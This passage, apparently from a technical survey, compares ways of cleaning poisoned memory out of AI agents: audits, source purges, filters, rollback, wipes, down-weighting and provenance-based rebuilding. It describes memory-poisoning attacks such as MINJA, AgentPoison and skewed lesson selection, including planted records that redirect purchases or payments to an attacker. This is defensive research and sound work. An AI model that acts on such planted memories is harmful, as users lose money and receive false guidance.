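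No one knows how complete the graphs of deployed agents are. Wang, Zhang and colleagues reviewed 71 works and found no benchmark that tests the whole provenance chain. An operator can at least test a graph by planting a harmless marked record, letting the agent summarise and reuse it, and checking whether the search finds every item that contains the marker.

### Stores with no provenance

Many agents don't record which items each memory was derived from, and nobody can reliably add that information later. The only evidence left is the agent's behaviour, which an investigator can test by removing a memory and checking whether the bad answer changes. *MemAudit* (Tan, Yao and colleagues, 2026) develops this idea into an auditing method.

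It begins with a harmful event, consisting of a question q, the agent's bad answer y and the memories the agent retrieved. For each retrieved memory m, the method removes m from the store M, runs the question again and computes

influence(m) = h(q, y) − h(q, y₋ₘ)

Here y₋ₘ is the new answer, and h is 1 for a harmful answer and 0 for a harmless one. A memory scores 1 if removing it makes the answer harmless, and 0 if removing it changes nothing.

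This works when a single memory is responsible. In the travel assistant, both c and p still name the fake provider after r5 is deleted. If the investigator removes only one of them, the assistant answers from the other. Both therefore score 1 − 1 = 0, and the test misses two contaminated items. Testing pairs would reveal them, but the number of combinations grows quickly with the number of suspected items.

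Tan and colleagues assume that a poisoned memory tends to contradict others on the same subject, so they add a second score, for anomaly. An embedding model measures how similar two memories are, and a second model estimates whether they conflict. To get a memory's anomaly score, the method multiplies similarity by conflict for each of its neighbours and adds up the results. It then ranks all memories by a weighted average of the two scores, 60% influence and 40% anomaly, and removes those at the top.

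The researchers tested it on MINJA attacks. In the question-answering task, 20% of the memories were poisoned, and these made the agent give wrong answers to questions containing the word "food". In the shopping task, 15% were poisoned, and these redirected toothbrush purchases to a particular product. The table gives the attack's success rate before and after the removals.

| Task and model | Before | Influence only | Anomaly only | Both |
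|---|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, GPT-4o | 70.0% | 32.0% | 46.0% | 0% |
| Questions, GPT-4o-mini | 50.0% | 34.0% | 32.0% | 0% |
| Questions, DeepSeek | 70.0% | 28.0% | 49.0% | 10.0% |
| Shopping, GPT-4o | 83.3% | 48.3% | 47.2% | 0% |
| Shopping, GPT-4o-mini | 80.0% | 46.1% | 45.0% | 0% |
| Shopping, DeepSeek | 80.0% | 45.6% | 50.0% | 0% |

Deleting the same number of memories at random left the attack about as successful as before, so the gain comes from the ranking. (For DeepSeek on questions, the paper gives 10% in its main results but 0% in a later table for the same share of poisoned memories.)

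The zero success rates depend heavily on the weighting. When influence had a weight of 40% or 80% instead of 60%, the attack still succeeded in 19% to 40% of cases. An operator facing an unknown attack could not know the best weight in advance. The researchers also measured success on the same tasks that had supplied the harmful events, so the figures don't show whether other questions would bring out poisoned memories that the audit missed.

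The method performed much worse when Wang, Yu and colleagues adapted it for comparison with their own, even though they gave it access to the correct answers when scoring influence. It removed only 31% of the faulty memories in their 150 cases and 58% in the 50 adapted cases. Many of the faulty memories were outdated facts or another user's preferences, which don't necessarily contradict anything else in the store.

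This kind of audit also can't start until someone notices harm and can run the event again. The anomaly score covers the whole store, but the influence test covers only the memories the agent retrieved for that event, and each one requires a rerun. If the event was a question about a cancelled flight, the agent may not have retrieved skill k. The audit would then have no evidence of the skill's influence and could catch it only if it conflicted with other memories. Where the agent keeps partial provenance, the audit is more useful for finding a first suspicious record, whose links then lead to the rest.

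The audit is much less effective once poisoned memories become common. With 25% of the memories poisoned in the question-answering task, the attack still succeeded in 40% to 70% of cases after the audit. In the shopping task, with 24% poisoned, it succeeded in 80% to 87%. Tan and colleagues explain that the poisoned memories then support one another, so removing one changes little and none looks out of place. An agent that has spent weeks summarising and reusing a single false claim could produce the same pattern with no further work by the attacker. For a memory store this heavily poisoned, Tan and colleagues suggest rolling back or sanitising the whole store.

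## How far purging, rollback and a full reset go without rebuilding

Tracing and auditing take time and can miss things, so an operator may prefer a response that needs no provenance graph and rebuilds nothing. The travel assistant's store holds 6 affected items and 15 unaffected ones. Five common responses would treat them as follows.

| Response | Affected items left in the store | Unaffected items lost |
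|---|---|---|
| Delete everything labelled as web content | s2, p, c and k | None |
| Filter out suspicious wording | All six | None |
| Restore a snapshot from before r5 | None | r6, r7, r8 and their embeddings |
| Wipe the store | None | All 15 |
| Lower the weight of suspect memories | All six, though searches may stop returning some | None |

This assumes that the assistant labelled all its derived data as its own writing, that r5 is worded innocently, and that summary s1 already existed when r5 arrived.

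### Deleting by source

A purge by source deletes every memory whose label names an untrusted origin. Munirathinam (2026), in *memorywire*, compared it with six other recovery procedures. memorywire is a shared format for writing, reading and deleting memories across different memory products, and each memory in it can carry a source label. The test, PurgeBench, plants 30 poisoned entries in a store, runs one procedure and computes a score called recovery completeness:

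RC = (2 × ER × UR) / (ER + UR) × RR

ER measures eradication of the poison, UR measures how much of the store's usefulness remains, and RR measures how well the store stays free of the poison afterwards. The fraction is the harmonic mean of ER and UR, which is low if either one is low. Doing nothing makes ER zero and wiping the store makes UR zero, so both score zero.

The five classes of entry are direct, laundered, entangled, dormant and procedural. An entangled entry is a directive inside an otherwise legitimate memory from a trusted source. Judging by their names, direct entries are planted openly, laundered entries have a disguised origin, dormant entries wait for a trigger, and procedural entries are poisoned procedures.

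Purging by source scored 0.64, the best of the seven, and eradicated every class except the entangled one. If the classes are equal in size, its ER was 0.8, and perfect results on the other measures would have given a score of 2 × 0.8 × 1 / 1.8 = 0.89. The purge must therefore also have removed some useful memories or let some poison return.

No non-destructive procedure removed any of the entangled entries, because deleting an entry to remove its directive also deletes the true content around it. memorywire's recovery tool sets such entries aside for a person to review, and Munirathinam suggests that future tools might cut out only the offending passage. This is the test's most important result for derived data, because an ordinary summariser produces this kind of entry, the hardest class in the benchmark, from a poisoned record. Summary s2 has much the same form, with one false statement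 among three true ones under the assistant's own name.

The purge's success with laundered entries depends on labels that still identify them as untrusted. Xu and colleagues found that summarisers usually present outside content as the user's own history, and a purge would miss a memory labelled that way. A platform that keeps the original label through consolidation, as AWS's metadata feature can, would let a purge catch more of these memories. PurgeBench doesn't measure this, because its entries are planted rather than derived by an agent.

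Munirathinam built both the benchmark and the winning tool, and ran the test on one database. Other stores may behave differently. Deleting a memory by its identifier has no effect through memorywire's adapter for Cognee, another memory product, so an operator should check that a purge took place.

A purge also has nothing to delete when every source record is true. *MemForm* (2026) describes attacks that change only which of an agent's experiences go into a lesson, or their order. In one example, an agent that manages software releases draws a lesson from past failures. Given a fair selection, it learns to restart a failing service only if the new release is confined to a small trial with no live customers, and otherwise to go back to the previous release. But if an attacker selects the failures, all of them genuine, the agent wrongly learns to restart the service whenever a health check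 fails.

### Filtering by content

Content detectors from Agent Memory Guard, an open-source tool from the security organisation OWASP, scored 0.036 on PurgeBench, barely more than doing nothing. According to Help Net Security's *OWASP Agent Memory Guard* (2026), they look for signs of prompt injection, leaked secrets and personal data, changes to protected fields, and entries of unusual size. A plausible false fact has none of these features. The tool normally screens memories as the agent reads and writes them, so the low score measures its use for cleanup, not how well it screens new memories.

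Other filters had mixed results. *Forgetting is Not Always Bad* (Liu, Liang and colleagues, 2026) tested three on a hospital-records agent running GPT-5.4-mini: one that removes text a language model finds improbable, a small trained classifier, and a language model acting as auditor. The attack, AgentPoison, plants records that the agent retrieves when a question contains a trigger phrase. On one hospital database, the attack still succeeded every time, whichever filter was used. On another, the filters cut its success rate from 100% to between 18% and 38%. An operator can't tell in advance which result to expect.

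### Asking the agent to repair its own memory

An agent that can edit its memory can also try to clean it up. *MEMSECBENCH* (Chen, Xie and colleagues, 2026) tested this in 310 cases from software work, office work and daily life, using 24 combinations of two agent programs (OpenClaw and Hermes), four memory systems and three language models. In each case, malicious content reached the agent during an ordinary task. If the agent stored it, which happened in 84.2% of cases on average, the researchers made two copies of the poisoned memory, one to test whether the content would cause harm and the other to test repair.

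The repair request used the same neutral wording in every case and did not identify the false content. A judge model then compared the memory before and after the repair on two criteria. A repair passed on removal if the false content was gone or neutralised, and on preservation if every listed benign memory still in the store before the repair kept its meaning. The agent's own report of what it had deleted did not count as evidence.

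On average, 86.3% of the poisoned cases passed the removal check and 62.5% passed the preservation check, but only 56.1% passed both. The four possible outcomes therefore break down like this:

| | Benign memories kept | At least one benign memory lost |
|---|---|---|
| False content removed | 56.1% | 30.2% |
| False content still present | 6.4% | 7.3% |

Collateral damage was far more common than surviving poison. An operator who checks only whether the poison is gone would miss the damage in 30% of cases.

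The rate of full success ranged from 21.2% for the A-MEM memory system with Hermes to 93.3% for the same system with OpenClaw. Across all memory systems and models, OpenClaw averaged about 70% and Hermes about 42%, so the program that runs the agent can matter as much as the memory system. Small differences mean little, because each case ran only once per configuration and the judge agreed with human annotators on about 91% of a sample.

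These figures probably overstate how well the agents handle derived data. The repair began from the memory as it was just after the poisoning, before the agent had used the false content in a later task. A real agent may have had weeks to write that content into answers, plans and further summaries.

### Restoring an earlier snapshot

A snapshot is a saved copy of the whole store. Restoring one from before the attack removes the poisoned record and everything derived from it, even if the agent reworded the content or nobody logged which records came from which. It also removes a skewed lesson that isn't based on any false record, provided the snapshot predates the lesson.

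The notation in *MemoryDojo* (2026), a benchmark of memory poisoning, makes the limits easy to see. The memory after session t is

Mₜ = U(Mₜ₋₁, τₜ)

where τₜ is the record of what happened in session t and U stands for everything the memory system does when it writes, such as extracting facts or merging entries. Each state depends on the one before. If the poison enters in session s, then Mₛ and every later state can contain its effects, and the last state certain to be free of them is Mₛ₋₁. An operator who discovers the attack after session T and restores Mₛ₋₁ discards the memory of T − s + 1 sessions. For an attack in session 20, that is 6 sessions if the discovery comes after session 25, and 181 if it comes after session 200.

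A rollback is a good choice when the operator knows when the poison entered, has a snapshot from before then, and can do without what the agent learned afterwards. A coding agent that read a malicious file this morning may meet all three conditions, but a personal assistant that has tracked someone's travel plans for two months probably doesn't.

The longer a poisoned record lies dormant, the less useful rollback becomes, because more good work accumulates and old snapshots expire. In a constructed example from Chen, Xie and colleagues, an agent reads a supplier's document on 30 May and stores an attacker's payment instruction from it. The instruction does no harm until 13 July, when the agent sends a payment to the wrong account. If the operator keeps daily snapshots for 30 days, the oldest one left dates from 13 June and already contains the instruction. With longer retention, a clean snapshot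 would exist, but restoring it would erase more than six weeks of memory.

A rollback needs a snapshot taken before the earliest poisoned record was stored. *Recoverability as a System Primitive for Long-Horizon AI Agents* (2026) points out that a technically consistent snapshot can still hold a document that failed validation, so a system that automatically restores the latest snapshot may bring the poisoned state back. An operator who has not found every poisoned record can also choose the wrong snapshot. If an attacker planted one record in March and another in May, and the operator found only the one from May, a snapshot from April would look safe but still contain the one from March.

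Restoring memory doesn't reverse actions the agent has already taken, such as the misdirected payment. The restored agent also has no memory of the correct payments it made after the snapshot, so it might repeat them unless it checks the accounts first. *Safe to Resume?* (2026) examines security failures when agents resume from a checkpoint, including those caused by effects that persist outside the checkpoint.

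Research on rollback is scarce. *Always-On Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 435 works on agents with persistent state and found that only 27 offered any form of rollback, compared with 269 that dealt with retrieval. The 27 include three operations: reverting stored information, compensating for a half-finished task, and undoing an effect outside the agent, such as a payment. Ding and colleagues consider the last even rarer. Their count covers the literature rather than products in use. An ordinary database backup can restore stored data even if the agent software has no rollback function, but it can't identify the actions that a bad memory caused.

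### Wiping the store

A complete wipe needs no snapshot and no date. It removes all six affected items from the travel assistant's store, along with the user's home airport, hotel confirmation and changed return flight.

Restarting the agent differs from a full reset, although people may call both a reset. Singh and Singhal (2026) warn that patching the vulnerable component, changing passwords and restarting leave poisoned memory in place. The agent starts cleanly, then retrieves the same memory and acts on it again.

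Even a real wipe clears only the memory store and leaves running sessions, trained adapters and backups unchanged. The assistant may also reread the fake provider's page and store the same claim again. An empty memory makes this worse because it has no genuine records to offset the claim, as in Sunil and colleagues' hospital test.

Wiping makes sense for a new agent with little to lose, or for a store so contaminated that nobody can tell the good records from the bad. Most attacks still worked after Tan and colleagues' audit once about a quarter of the memories were poisoned. If the original records survive in a mailbox or document archive, the loss need not be permanent, but putting them back unchecked would restore the poison too.

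### Weakening suspect memories

Instead of deleting a suspect memory, an agent can make it harder to retrieve. This avoids an all-or-nothing decision about each record and is easier to reverse. DREAM, the method that Liu and colleagues propose, gives every memory m a weight w between 0 and 1 and ranks memories for a question q by

score(q, m) = w × cos(q, m)

To find suspects, DREAM adds a little random noise to each embedding, on the assumption that poisoned memories react to noise differently from ordinary ones. It then computes a stability score from three terms: the cosine between the noisy and original embeddings, a comparison of that cosine with the noisy embedding's similarity to the average of the whole store, and a term called semantic coherence. A memory becomes suspect if its score is more than 0.8 standard deviations below the mean.

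A suspect memory's weight then shrinks:

w_new = w × e^(−λ), with λ = λ₀ (1 + k s)(1 − c)

Here s is the level of suspicion and c is how often the memory has helped with successful tasks, both from 0 to 1. The constants λ₀ and k set how fast the weight falls. With the values used for the hospital agent, λ₀ = 0.4 and k = 10, a memory with s = 0.5 and c = 0 has λ = 0.4 × 6 = 2.4, and one step reduces its weight from 1 to about 0.09. In the travel assistant, r5 would then score about 0.09 instead of 1 on the question about the cancelled flight, well below the record about the change fee, which scores 0.96.

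The method was very effective in the researchers' tests. These are the results with GPT-5.4-mini on two hospital databases and a set of general-knowledge questions:

| Attack and data | Attack success, no defence | Attack success, DREAM | Accuracy, no defence | Accuracy, DREAM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AgentPoison, eICU | 100% | 2.1% | 70.8% | 85.0% |
| AgentPoison, MIMIC-III | 100% | 0% | 54.6% | 62.3% |
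| AgentPoison, StrategyQA | 60.0% | 0% | 26.2% | 61.2% |
| MINJA, eICU | 90.7% | 1.6% | 69.5% | 77.0% |
| MINJA, MIMIC-III | 63.4% | 0% | 44.2% | 49.1% |
| MINJA, StrategyQA | 90.8% | 12.0% | 28.5% | 58.4% |

The results may not carry over to an unknown attack, because the settings had to differ between the two kinds of agent and small changes to them sometimes had large effects. On eICU, AgentPoison succeeded about 2% of the time with λ₀ = 0.6, about 99% with 0.7 and 0.8, and less than 1% with 0.9. Nothing in the method explains these jumps, and an operator who doesn't know which memories are poisoned can't find the right value by trial.

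The explanation of how DREAM recognises poison is also weaker than it looks. Liu and colleagues report that the cosine between noisy and original embeddings hardly separates poisoned memories from good ones, while semantic coherence separates them clearly. But their formula computes coherence from that same cosine, and coherence always rises with it, so for the same noisy embeddings both measures rank the memories in the same order and must separate them equally well. The threshold is also relative, so if the stability scores followed a normal distribution, about 21% of memories would fall below it in each round, even in a store with no poison.

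The factor (1 − c) can also protect a false memory, because it slows the decay of memories that contributed to successful tasks. If the fake provider takes the user's money and sends a convincing confirmation, the assistant may record a success and raise c for r5. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that an attacker who knew how the noise test works could try to design memories that pass it.

The main gap for derived data is that the experiments did not test summaries or other artifacts made from poisoned records. Every memory in the hospital and question-answering setups was a past question paired with its solution. Lowering the weight of r5 does not change s2, which has its own text and would have its own embedding if the assistant indexed it. Weights also have no effect on a profile that the agent loads at the start of every session without a search.

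The weakened record stays in the store, and Ding and colleagues note that the right query can still retrieve a memory after this kind of decay. A background job that writes summaries may not use search weights, in which case it would include r5 in the next summary with the same weight as the genuine records.

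## Rebuilding derived memory from validated data

Rebuilding can remove the fake provider from the travel assistant's store without losing genuine records, as a rollback or a wipe would. The operator takes everything derived from r5 out of use and has the assistant write new versions from other records. A new summary s2, for example, would draw on r6, r7 and r8.

The new s2 will be only as reliable as those three records, so the operator has to decide which records to trust before rebuilding anything.

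### Which records to rebuild from

Validated data consists of records that have passed a check that justifies using them in a rebuild. Lying outside the affected set is not enough, because it means only that nobody has traced the record to poison they know about. MemoRepair, the repair method that Zhao and colleagues propose, makes no further check. After a deletion, it may rebuild from

Ret = V \ C(F),

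which is every item in the store V except the affected set C(F) of the known bad records F. Suppose the attacker had planted a second page, which calls ABC Travel the airline's partner, and nobody found it. That page would be in Ret, and a summary rebuilt from it would name the fake provider again. The operator might even trust the new summary more than the old one, because it has just been through a repair.

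*Forget the Lineage* (Ameur, Mokhtari and Bouzefrane, 2026) shows a related limit of LinEra, a memory store that makes a deleted record and everything derived from it unreadable. The paper proves that deleted content has no influence on what remains, provided that the agent logged everything its model saw and that the original records are independent of one another. Two records with the same claim violate the second condition. In the paper's example, a user mentions a door code in two messages, so deleting one leaves the code in the other. An attacker can plant a lie in several places so that it survives the deletion of one record.

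Checking a record's source takes the least work. Lin and colleagues propose that every stored item come from an authenticated source and pass an explicit permission check. This establishes who supplied a record but not whether it is true. Lin and colleagues also describe a study by Karunanidhi in which plain false statements got past content screening. Stronger penalties for untrusted sources could restore accuracy, but they could also exclude legitimate evidence. For example, if the travel assistant accepted only the user's messages, it would lose its record of a change fee it had read on the airline's website.

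Confirmation from a second source is stronger evidence, as long as that source is independent. Two web pages that copy the same text count as one source. The assistant's earlier recommendation of ABC Travel doesn't count as confirmation, because it came from r5. Lin and colleagues list such manufactured corroboration as one way a false claim gains apparent authority. The operator can avoid this problem by checking a source outside the memory store, provided they choose the source themselves and don't follow a link in the suspect record.

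A person can also review the records. VerificAgent, a system from Lin and colleagues, has people audit candidate memories before adding them to a fixed set. Reviewers need to see where each record came from, because r5 reads like ordinary travel advice. Human review is most useful for originals that mix true and false content, such as a genuine email thread with a false sentence inserted. Munirathinam found that no automatic procedure could clean such entries without losing the true part. Rebuilding solves this problem for a summary, which can draw on other sources, but not for an original.

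For the new s2, the checks might look like this. The sources are assumptions added to the example.

| Record | Source | Check before the rebuild |
|---|---|---|
| r6, change fee | A page on the airline's website | Open the airline's site directly and compare |
| r7, trip dates | The user's calendar | Compare with the hotel confirmation, r3 |
| r8, return flight a day later | An email in the airline's name | Look up the booking with the airline |

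Record r8 needs the most care, because anyone can write an email in an airline's name. If the operator can't confirm the change, the new s2 can leave it out or mark it as unconfirmed.

### Keeping the originals

Derived memory can be rebuilt only if the agent has kept its original records. Without them, the operator would have to edit the contaminated summary itself, which requires recognising every false statement in it. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) recommends keeping an unchangeable source record, separate from all summaries, profiles and extracted facts. Each derived item should include links to its source events and the versions of the extraction procedure and data format. A developer can then regenerate the derived data when a summary turns out to be wrong or incomplete.

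Originals also contain details that a summariser dropped. Zhu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *From Lossy to Verified*, give the example of a severe peanut allergy that becomes "dietary preferences" in a summary. An agent that has only the summary can't tell whether a snack is safe. Their memory system, TierMem, therefore keeps the full history in a lower level, divided into fixed pages of about 1,000 tokens with permanent identifiers, and an upper level of short summaries that link to the pages supporting them.

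When a question arrives, TierMem retrieves summaries first. A small trained model, the router, then assesses whether they contain enough evidence. If they do, the agent answers from them; otherwise, TierMem reads the linked pages and, if necessary, searches the rest of the history. It can then save what it found as a new summary with its own links.

The researchers compared this with using only summaries and with always reading the original pages, on two benchmarks of long conversations, LongMemEval and LoCoMo.

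| Method | LoCoMo accuracy | LoCoMo input tokens per question | LongMemEval accuracy | LongMemEval input tokens per question |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summaries only | 75.5% | 260 | 67.8% | 380 |
| TierMem with router | 85.1% | 3,980 | 75.2% | 4,895 |
| Original pages | 87.3% | 7,398 | 80.8% | 7,298 |

The token counts for TierMem include the router's own input. The paper's headline saving of 54.1% on LoCoMo excludes this input; including it reduces the saving to 46%. Of the 378 LoCoMo questions that the agent got wrong from summaries alone, 41.3% failed because the information was missing and 28.8% because the summary was too general, such as "her home country" instead of "Sweden". Links improved accuracy from 77.5% to 81.7% on the questions that TierMem passed to the original pages.

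A cleanup could follow these links from a summary back to the material for a new one, but TierMem doesn't perform the cleanup itself. In Zhao and colleagues' tests, it left more than 88% of the affected set available after a deletion. Its links also point to whole pages. Records r5 to r8 could all fit on one page, and a link to that page would not show which record a statement came from.

TierMem calls the findings it saves "verified", but this means only that they match a stored page, which may itself be false. If r5 is still in the history, TierMem can look up the emergency contact there, find ABC Travel Support, and save it as a verified finding. An unchangeable log therefore needs a way to exclude a page from both answers and rebuilds, even if an investigator can still read that page.

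### Withdrawing first, then rebuilding in order

MemoRepair begins by withdrawing the whole affected set so that the agent can't use it during the repair. When Zhao and colleagues omitted this step, the repair took 52% as long, but every affected item stayed available until the repair finished. During that time, someone could ask the travel assistant about a cancelled flight and get the fake provider's name. The assistant might then save the exchange, adding another item to clean up.

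Two other studies support withdrawing derived items along with their source. Lin and colleagues describe an experiment by Shang and colleagues in which an agent learned new skills from harmful old ones. Removing only the old skills recovered little of the lost performance, while removing everything learned from them as well recovered more, but not all. Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *MemShift*, tested a version of Mem0 that never deletes a memory. Adding a rule that invalidates a memory once its source record is gone raised the share of correct answers about changed facts by 35.9 percentage points after deletions.

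Next, MemoRepair assigns each withdrawn artifact one of four modes. "Recompute" reruns a repeatable calculation. "Regenerate" has a language model write a new version of a summary or a written procedure. A third mode changes the weights of a trained skill. "Remove" applies when there is nothing suitable to rebuild from. For the travel assistant, the assignments would be as follows.

| Artifact | Mode | Inputs for the new version |
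|---|---|---|
| Embedding e5 | Remove | None, because r5 was its only source |
| Summary s2 | Regenerate | r6, r7 and r8 |
| Profile p | Regenerate | s1 and the new s2 |
| Cached answer c | Recompute | The new p |
| Skill k | Regenerate | The new s2 and the new c |

This treats c as repeatable, which requires model settings that give the same reply to the same input.

The assistant must write each item after its inputs, so it starts with s2, then writes p, c and k in that order. If it wrote p first from the old s2, ABC Travel would be back in the profile. The order depends on how the operator plans to make the new versions, which may differ from how the assistant made the old ones. For example, an operator who can write the skill from s2 alone doesn't have to wait for c.

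Each new version then goes through validation, and the agent gets it back only if it and all the rebuilt artifacts it depends on pass. If the new s2 fails, p, c and k stay withdrawn, even if they look good.

Other repair methods use similar rules. Wang and colleagues replay an agent's affected steps in their original order and withhold each invalid claim until a replacement exists, so no later step can cite it. *MemTX* (2026) describes a system that revokes derived beliefs outright but quarantines summaries, profiles and index entries until it can rebuild them from surviving sources. The system logs an obligation to compensate for reversible outside actions but doesn't undo them itself. MemoRepair doesn't cover outside actions, so a payment to ABC Travel would need separate treatment.

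### Choosing what is worth rebuilding

Some artifacts cost more to rebuild than they are worth, but a cheap and useful one may depend on an expensive one. MemoRepair therefore chooses them together. Each artifact i has a value wᵢ and a cost cᵢ (with a subscript, c means a cost rather than the cached answer). The variable xᵢ is 1 if the operator rebuilds the artifact and 0 otherwise, and λ sets how heavily costs count. The aim is to

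maximise Σᵢ (wᵢ − λcᵢ) xᵢ

subject to xᵢ ≤ xⱼ whenever rebuilding i requires the new version of j. This condition, called predecessor closure, means that choosing an artifact also means choosing everything it needs. Artifacts whose repair cannot run have x = 0.

Here are invented values and costs for the travel assistant, with λ = 1.

| Artifact | Value | Cost | Value minus cost | Requires |
|---|---|---|---|---|
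| s2 | 3 | 4 | −1 | No other rebuilt artifact |
| p | 5 | 2 | 3 | s2 |
| c | 1 | 2 | −1 | p |
| k | 2 | 2.5 | −0.5 | s2 and c |

Only p has a positive score, but it requires s2, which scores −1. Together they score −1 + 3 = 2, the best possible total. A procedure that judged one artifact at a time would reject s2 and never reach p.

With four artifacts, a person can compare all the options. For larger sets, Zhao and colleagues turn the choice into a minimum-cut problem, which standard algorithms solve exactly and quickly. The problem can be pictured as a network of pipes between a source and a sink. Each artifact with a positive score has a pipe from the source, as wide as its score, and each artifact with a negative score has a pipe to the sink, as wide as its loss. Pipes too wide to be worth cutting run from each artifact to every artifact it requires.

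A cut removes enough pipes to separate the source from the sink, and the artifacts left on the source's side are the ones to rebuild. Cutting a pipe from the source loses an artifact's gain, and cutting a pipe to the sink accepts an artifact's loss. The cut with the smallest total width therefore minimizes the sum of lost gains and accepted losses, which maximizes the total score. The very wide pipes enforce the dependencies, because keeping p on the source's side without s2 would mean cutting one of them.

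| Artifacts rebuilt | Gains given up | Losses accepted | Size of cut | Total score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3 | 0 | 3 | 0 |
| s2 | 3 | 1 | 4 | −1 |
| s2, p | 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| s2, p, c | 0 | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| s2, p, c, k | 0 | 2.5 | 2.5 | 0.5 |

In every row, the score is the sum of all possible gains, which is 3, minus the size of the cut. Leaving out c and k is safe because they stay withdrawn. The assistant will use the new profile to answer the next question about a cancelled flight, and it can cache that reply. It loses the skill until someone decides to rebuild it.

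The result depends heavily on λ. In this example, any value below two thirds selects all four artifacts, and any value above four thirds selects none. Zhao and colleagues used 0.3 in their main experiments, where raising it further would have saved little cost per repair lost. The artifacts' values and costs matter just as much, and Chu (2026) points out in *When Evidence Changes* that the method takes them as fixed inputs. An operator would have to estimate what a user profile is worth in units comparable to the cost of a model call.

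### How much the repair restored

Zhao and colleagues compared MemoRepair with attempting every repair that could run, and with a greedy rule that ranks artifacts by their ratio of value to cost. The table shows the percentage of repairable artifacts that passed validation and returned to use. An artifact is repairable if MemoRepair assigned it a mode other than removal. Costs are relative to attempting every repair.

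| Benchmark and change | Returned, all attempted | Returned, MemoRepair | Returned, greedy | Cost, MemoRepair | Cost, greedy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ToolBench, deletion | 24.6% | 22.4% | 20.3% | 0.61 | 0.72 |
| ToolBench, correction | 48.8% | 45.1% | 41.2% | 0.57 | 0.62 |
| ToolBench, changed interface | 38.7% | 36.5% | 31.4% | 0.66 | 0.76 |
| MemoryArena, deletion | 5.5% | 5.1% | 4.2% | 0.62 | 0.70 |
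| MemoryArena, correction | 35.6% | 33.1% | 28.6% | 0.76 | 0.83 |
| MemoryArena, changed interface | 18.4% | 17.0% | 14.2% | 0.64 | 0.71 |

MemoRepair returned 91% to 94% of what the exhaustive approach did, at 57% to 76% of the cost. It also returned more than the greedy rule at a lower cost in every case, so choosing the artifacts jointly helps. But more than half of the repairable artifacts stayed out of use even when the researchers attempted every repair.

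No withdrawn artifact remained available in any of these tests. This follows from the design, because the method withdraws every artifact it can reach through the provenance graph, and these graphs were complete. If links had been missing, some affected artifacts would have stayed in use. Withdrawing the affected artifacts without rebuilding any of them also gives zero exposure.

Deletion left the least that could be rebuilt. On MemoryArena, many of the affected artifacts were records or final answers that needed the deleted item as input, so the method could not repair them. A correction supplies a replacement, which the method adds to the permitted inputs. Replacing a false record after a poisoning attack may therefore be better than only deleting it. For example, if the operator finds the airline's real number for urgent rebooking and stores it in place of r5, the assistant can rebuild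 the cached answer and the skill with that number.

Rebuilding after deletions worked much better for Ameur and colleagues. They deleted 1% of the turns in ten LoCoMo conversations, along with every memory derived from those turns, which left 831 of 2,229 derived memories. On questions whose evidence had survived, the agent's score fell from 27.8 to 13.8 on a 100-point scale of word overlap with the correct answers. The score rose to 27.9 after a Qwen model with 7 billion parameters rewrote the lost memories from the surviving records. The results probably differ from MemoryArena's because the agents had made their memories differently. LoCoMo memories drew on an average of about 180 turns, directly or through earlier summaries, so losing a few turns left plenty of material. Summary s2 resembles these memories because three of its four sources survive.

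Zhao and colleagues' task score does not show whether repair helped an agent complete its work. For a task that uses A affected artifacts, U of which have no validated replacement and L of which are still available in their old version, the score is

s = 1 − (U + L/2) / A.

If a task uses s2 and p and the operator withdraws both without replacing them, s = 1 − 2/2 = 0, even if the agent finds the change fee in r6 and answers correctly. If the operator does nothing, both artifacts lack replacements and are still available, so s = 1 − (2 + 1)/2 = −0.5. The score therefore measures which artifacts are available, so the formula itself creates part of the difference between policies.

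The reported figures are puzzling even as such a count. If the same tasks use the same artifacts under both policies, doing nothing should lose exactly 1.5 times as many points as withdrawing everything. On ToolBench, the reported losses after deletions are 2.78 points for doing nothing and 1.96 for withdrawing everything, a ratio of 1.42. On MemoryArena they are 4.44 and 4.00, a ratio of 1.11. The paper doesn't explain the discrepancy, which matters because MemoRepair, with losses of 1.60 and 3.79 points, has only a small lead over withdrawing everything.

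### Checking each new version

The validation step differs by mode. For a recomputed artifact, it checks whether a replay gives a consistent result. For a regenerated one, it checks the format (the schema) and whether earlier tasks still work with the new version. Procedures that call tools run in an isolated test environment. Trained skills are tested to check whether what should have been removed is gone and whether the abilities that should remain still work.

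To see how much each part contributes, Zhao and colleagues measured the false-pass rate, which is how often a check approves a new version it should reject.

| Check | False-pass rate |
|---|---|
| Format only | 88.6% |
| Earlier tasks only | 29.8% |
| Full validation | 0% |

A format check alone is almost worthless, and rerunning old tasks still misses many failures. The zero false-pass rate for full validation calls for some caution because the researchers don't state how they independently decided that a pass was false. If they used full validation itself as the standard, the rate is zero by definition. They also warn that an artifact can pass all the tests and still be wrong in a later situation.

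General tests of this kind may also miss the poison. If the new s2 still mentioned ABC Travel because of the undiscovered second page, it would have the correct format, and the assistant would answer "When do I fly home?" correctly. The operator also needs to ask about a cancelled flight. Checking what the new version leaves out is equally important, because Chen and colleagues found more repairs that lost benign memories than repairs that left false content behind.

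### Mistakes that a rewrite introduces

A language model can write a wrong summary from correct records. How often this happens depends on what the artifact contains. MemShift includes facts that the model can read off a single record, such as a friend's employer, and values that follow from a user's own definition, such as a list of important contacts. The user might define these as people with at least a certain number of one-off meetings in a recent period. To update the list, the model has to find the one-off meetings in that period and count them for each person.

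In these tests, Xu and colleagues changed the records or the definitions, then had four open models with 8 to 20 billion parameters derive the values again. No model got more than 25% of the changed definition-based values right after any kind of change, while ordinary code that applied the definition got at least 91% right. For other facts, three of the four models were nearly as accurate as the code.

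More capable models did better when they had all the evidence. Claude Sonnet 5.5 got 91.8% of the changed values right when it received every relevant record in structured form, but only 50.0% when it received a limited selection. The code got 97.3%. Qwen3.5-9B got only 7.1% even with every record, so its problem was the calculation rather than missing information.

An operator should recompute totals, lists and deadlines with code wherever possible and use the language model only for text. A model can write the code, but the result needs checking. After deletions, programs written by Qwen3.5-9B were 15.1 percentage points less accurate on simple facts than the model's own rewriting, mainly because they returned values for records that no longer existed.

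A correct rebuild doesn't guarantee a correct answer either. Chu tested repair on intensive-care records with two 7-billion-parameter models. When a new version of a medication order changed a drug's strength, the agent listed the new strength for 8 or 9 of 13 patients after a rebuild, but for all 13 when it reread the current documents. In every miss, the agent's memory contained the new strength. The groups are small, and none of the comparisons between rereading and repair of this kind was statistically significant on the stricter measure, which also required the agent to keep every other drug.

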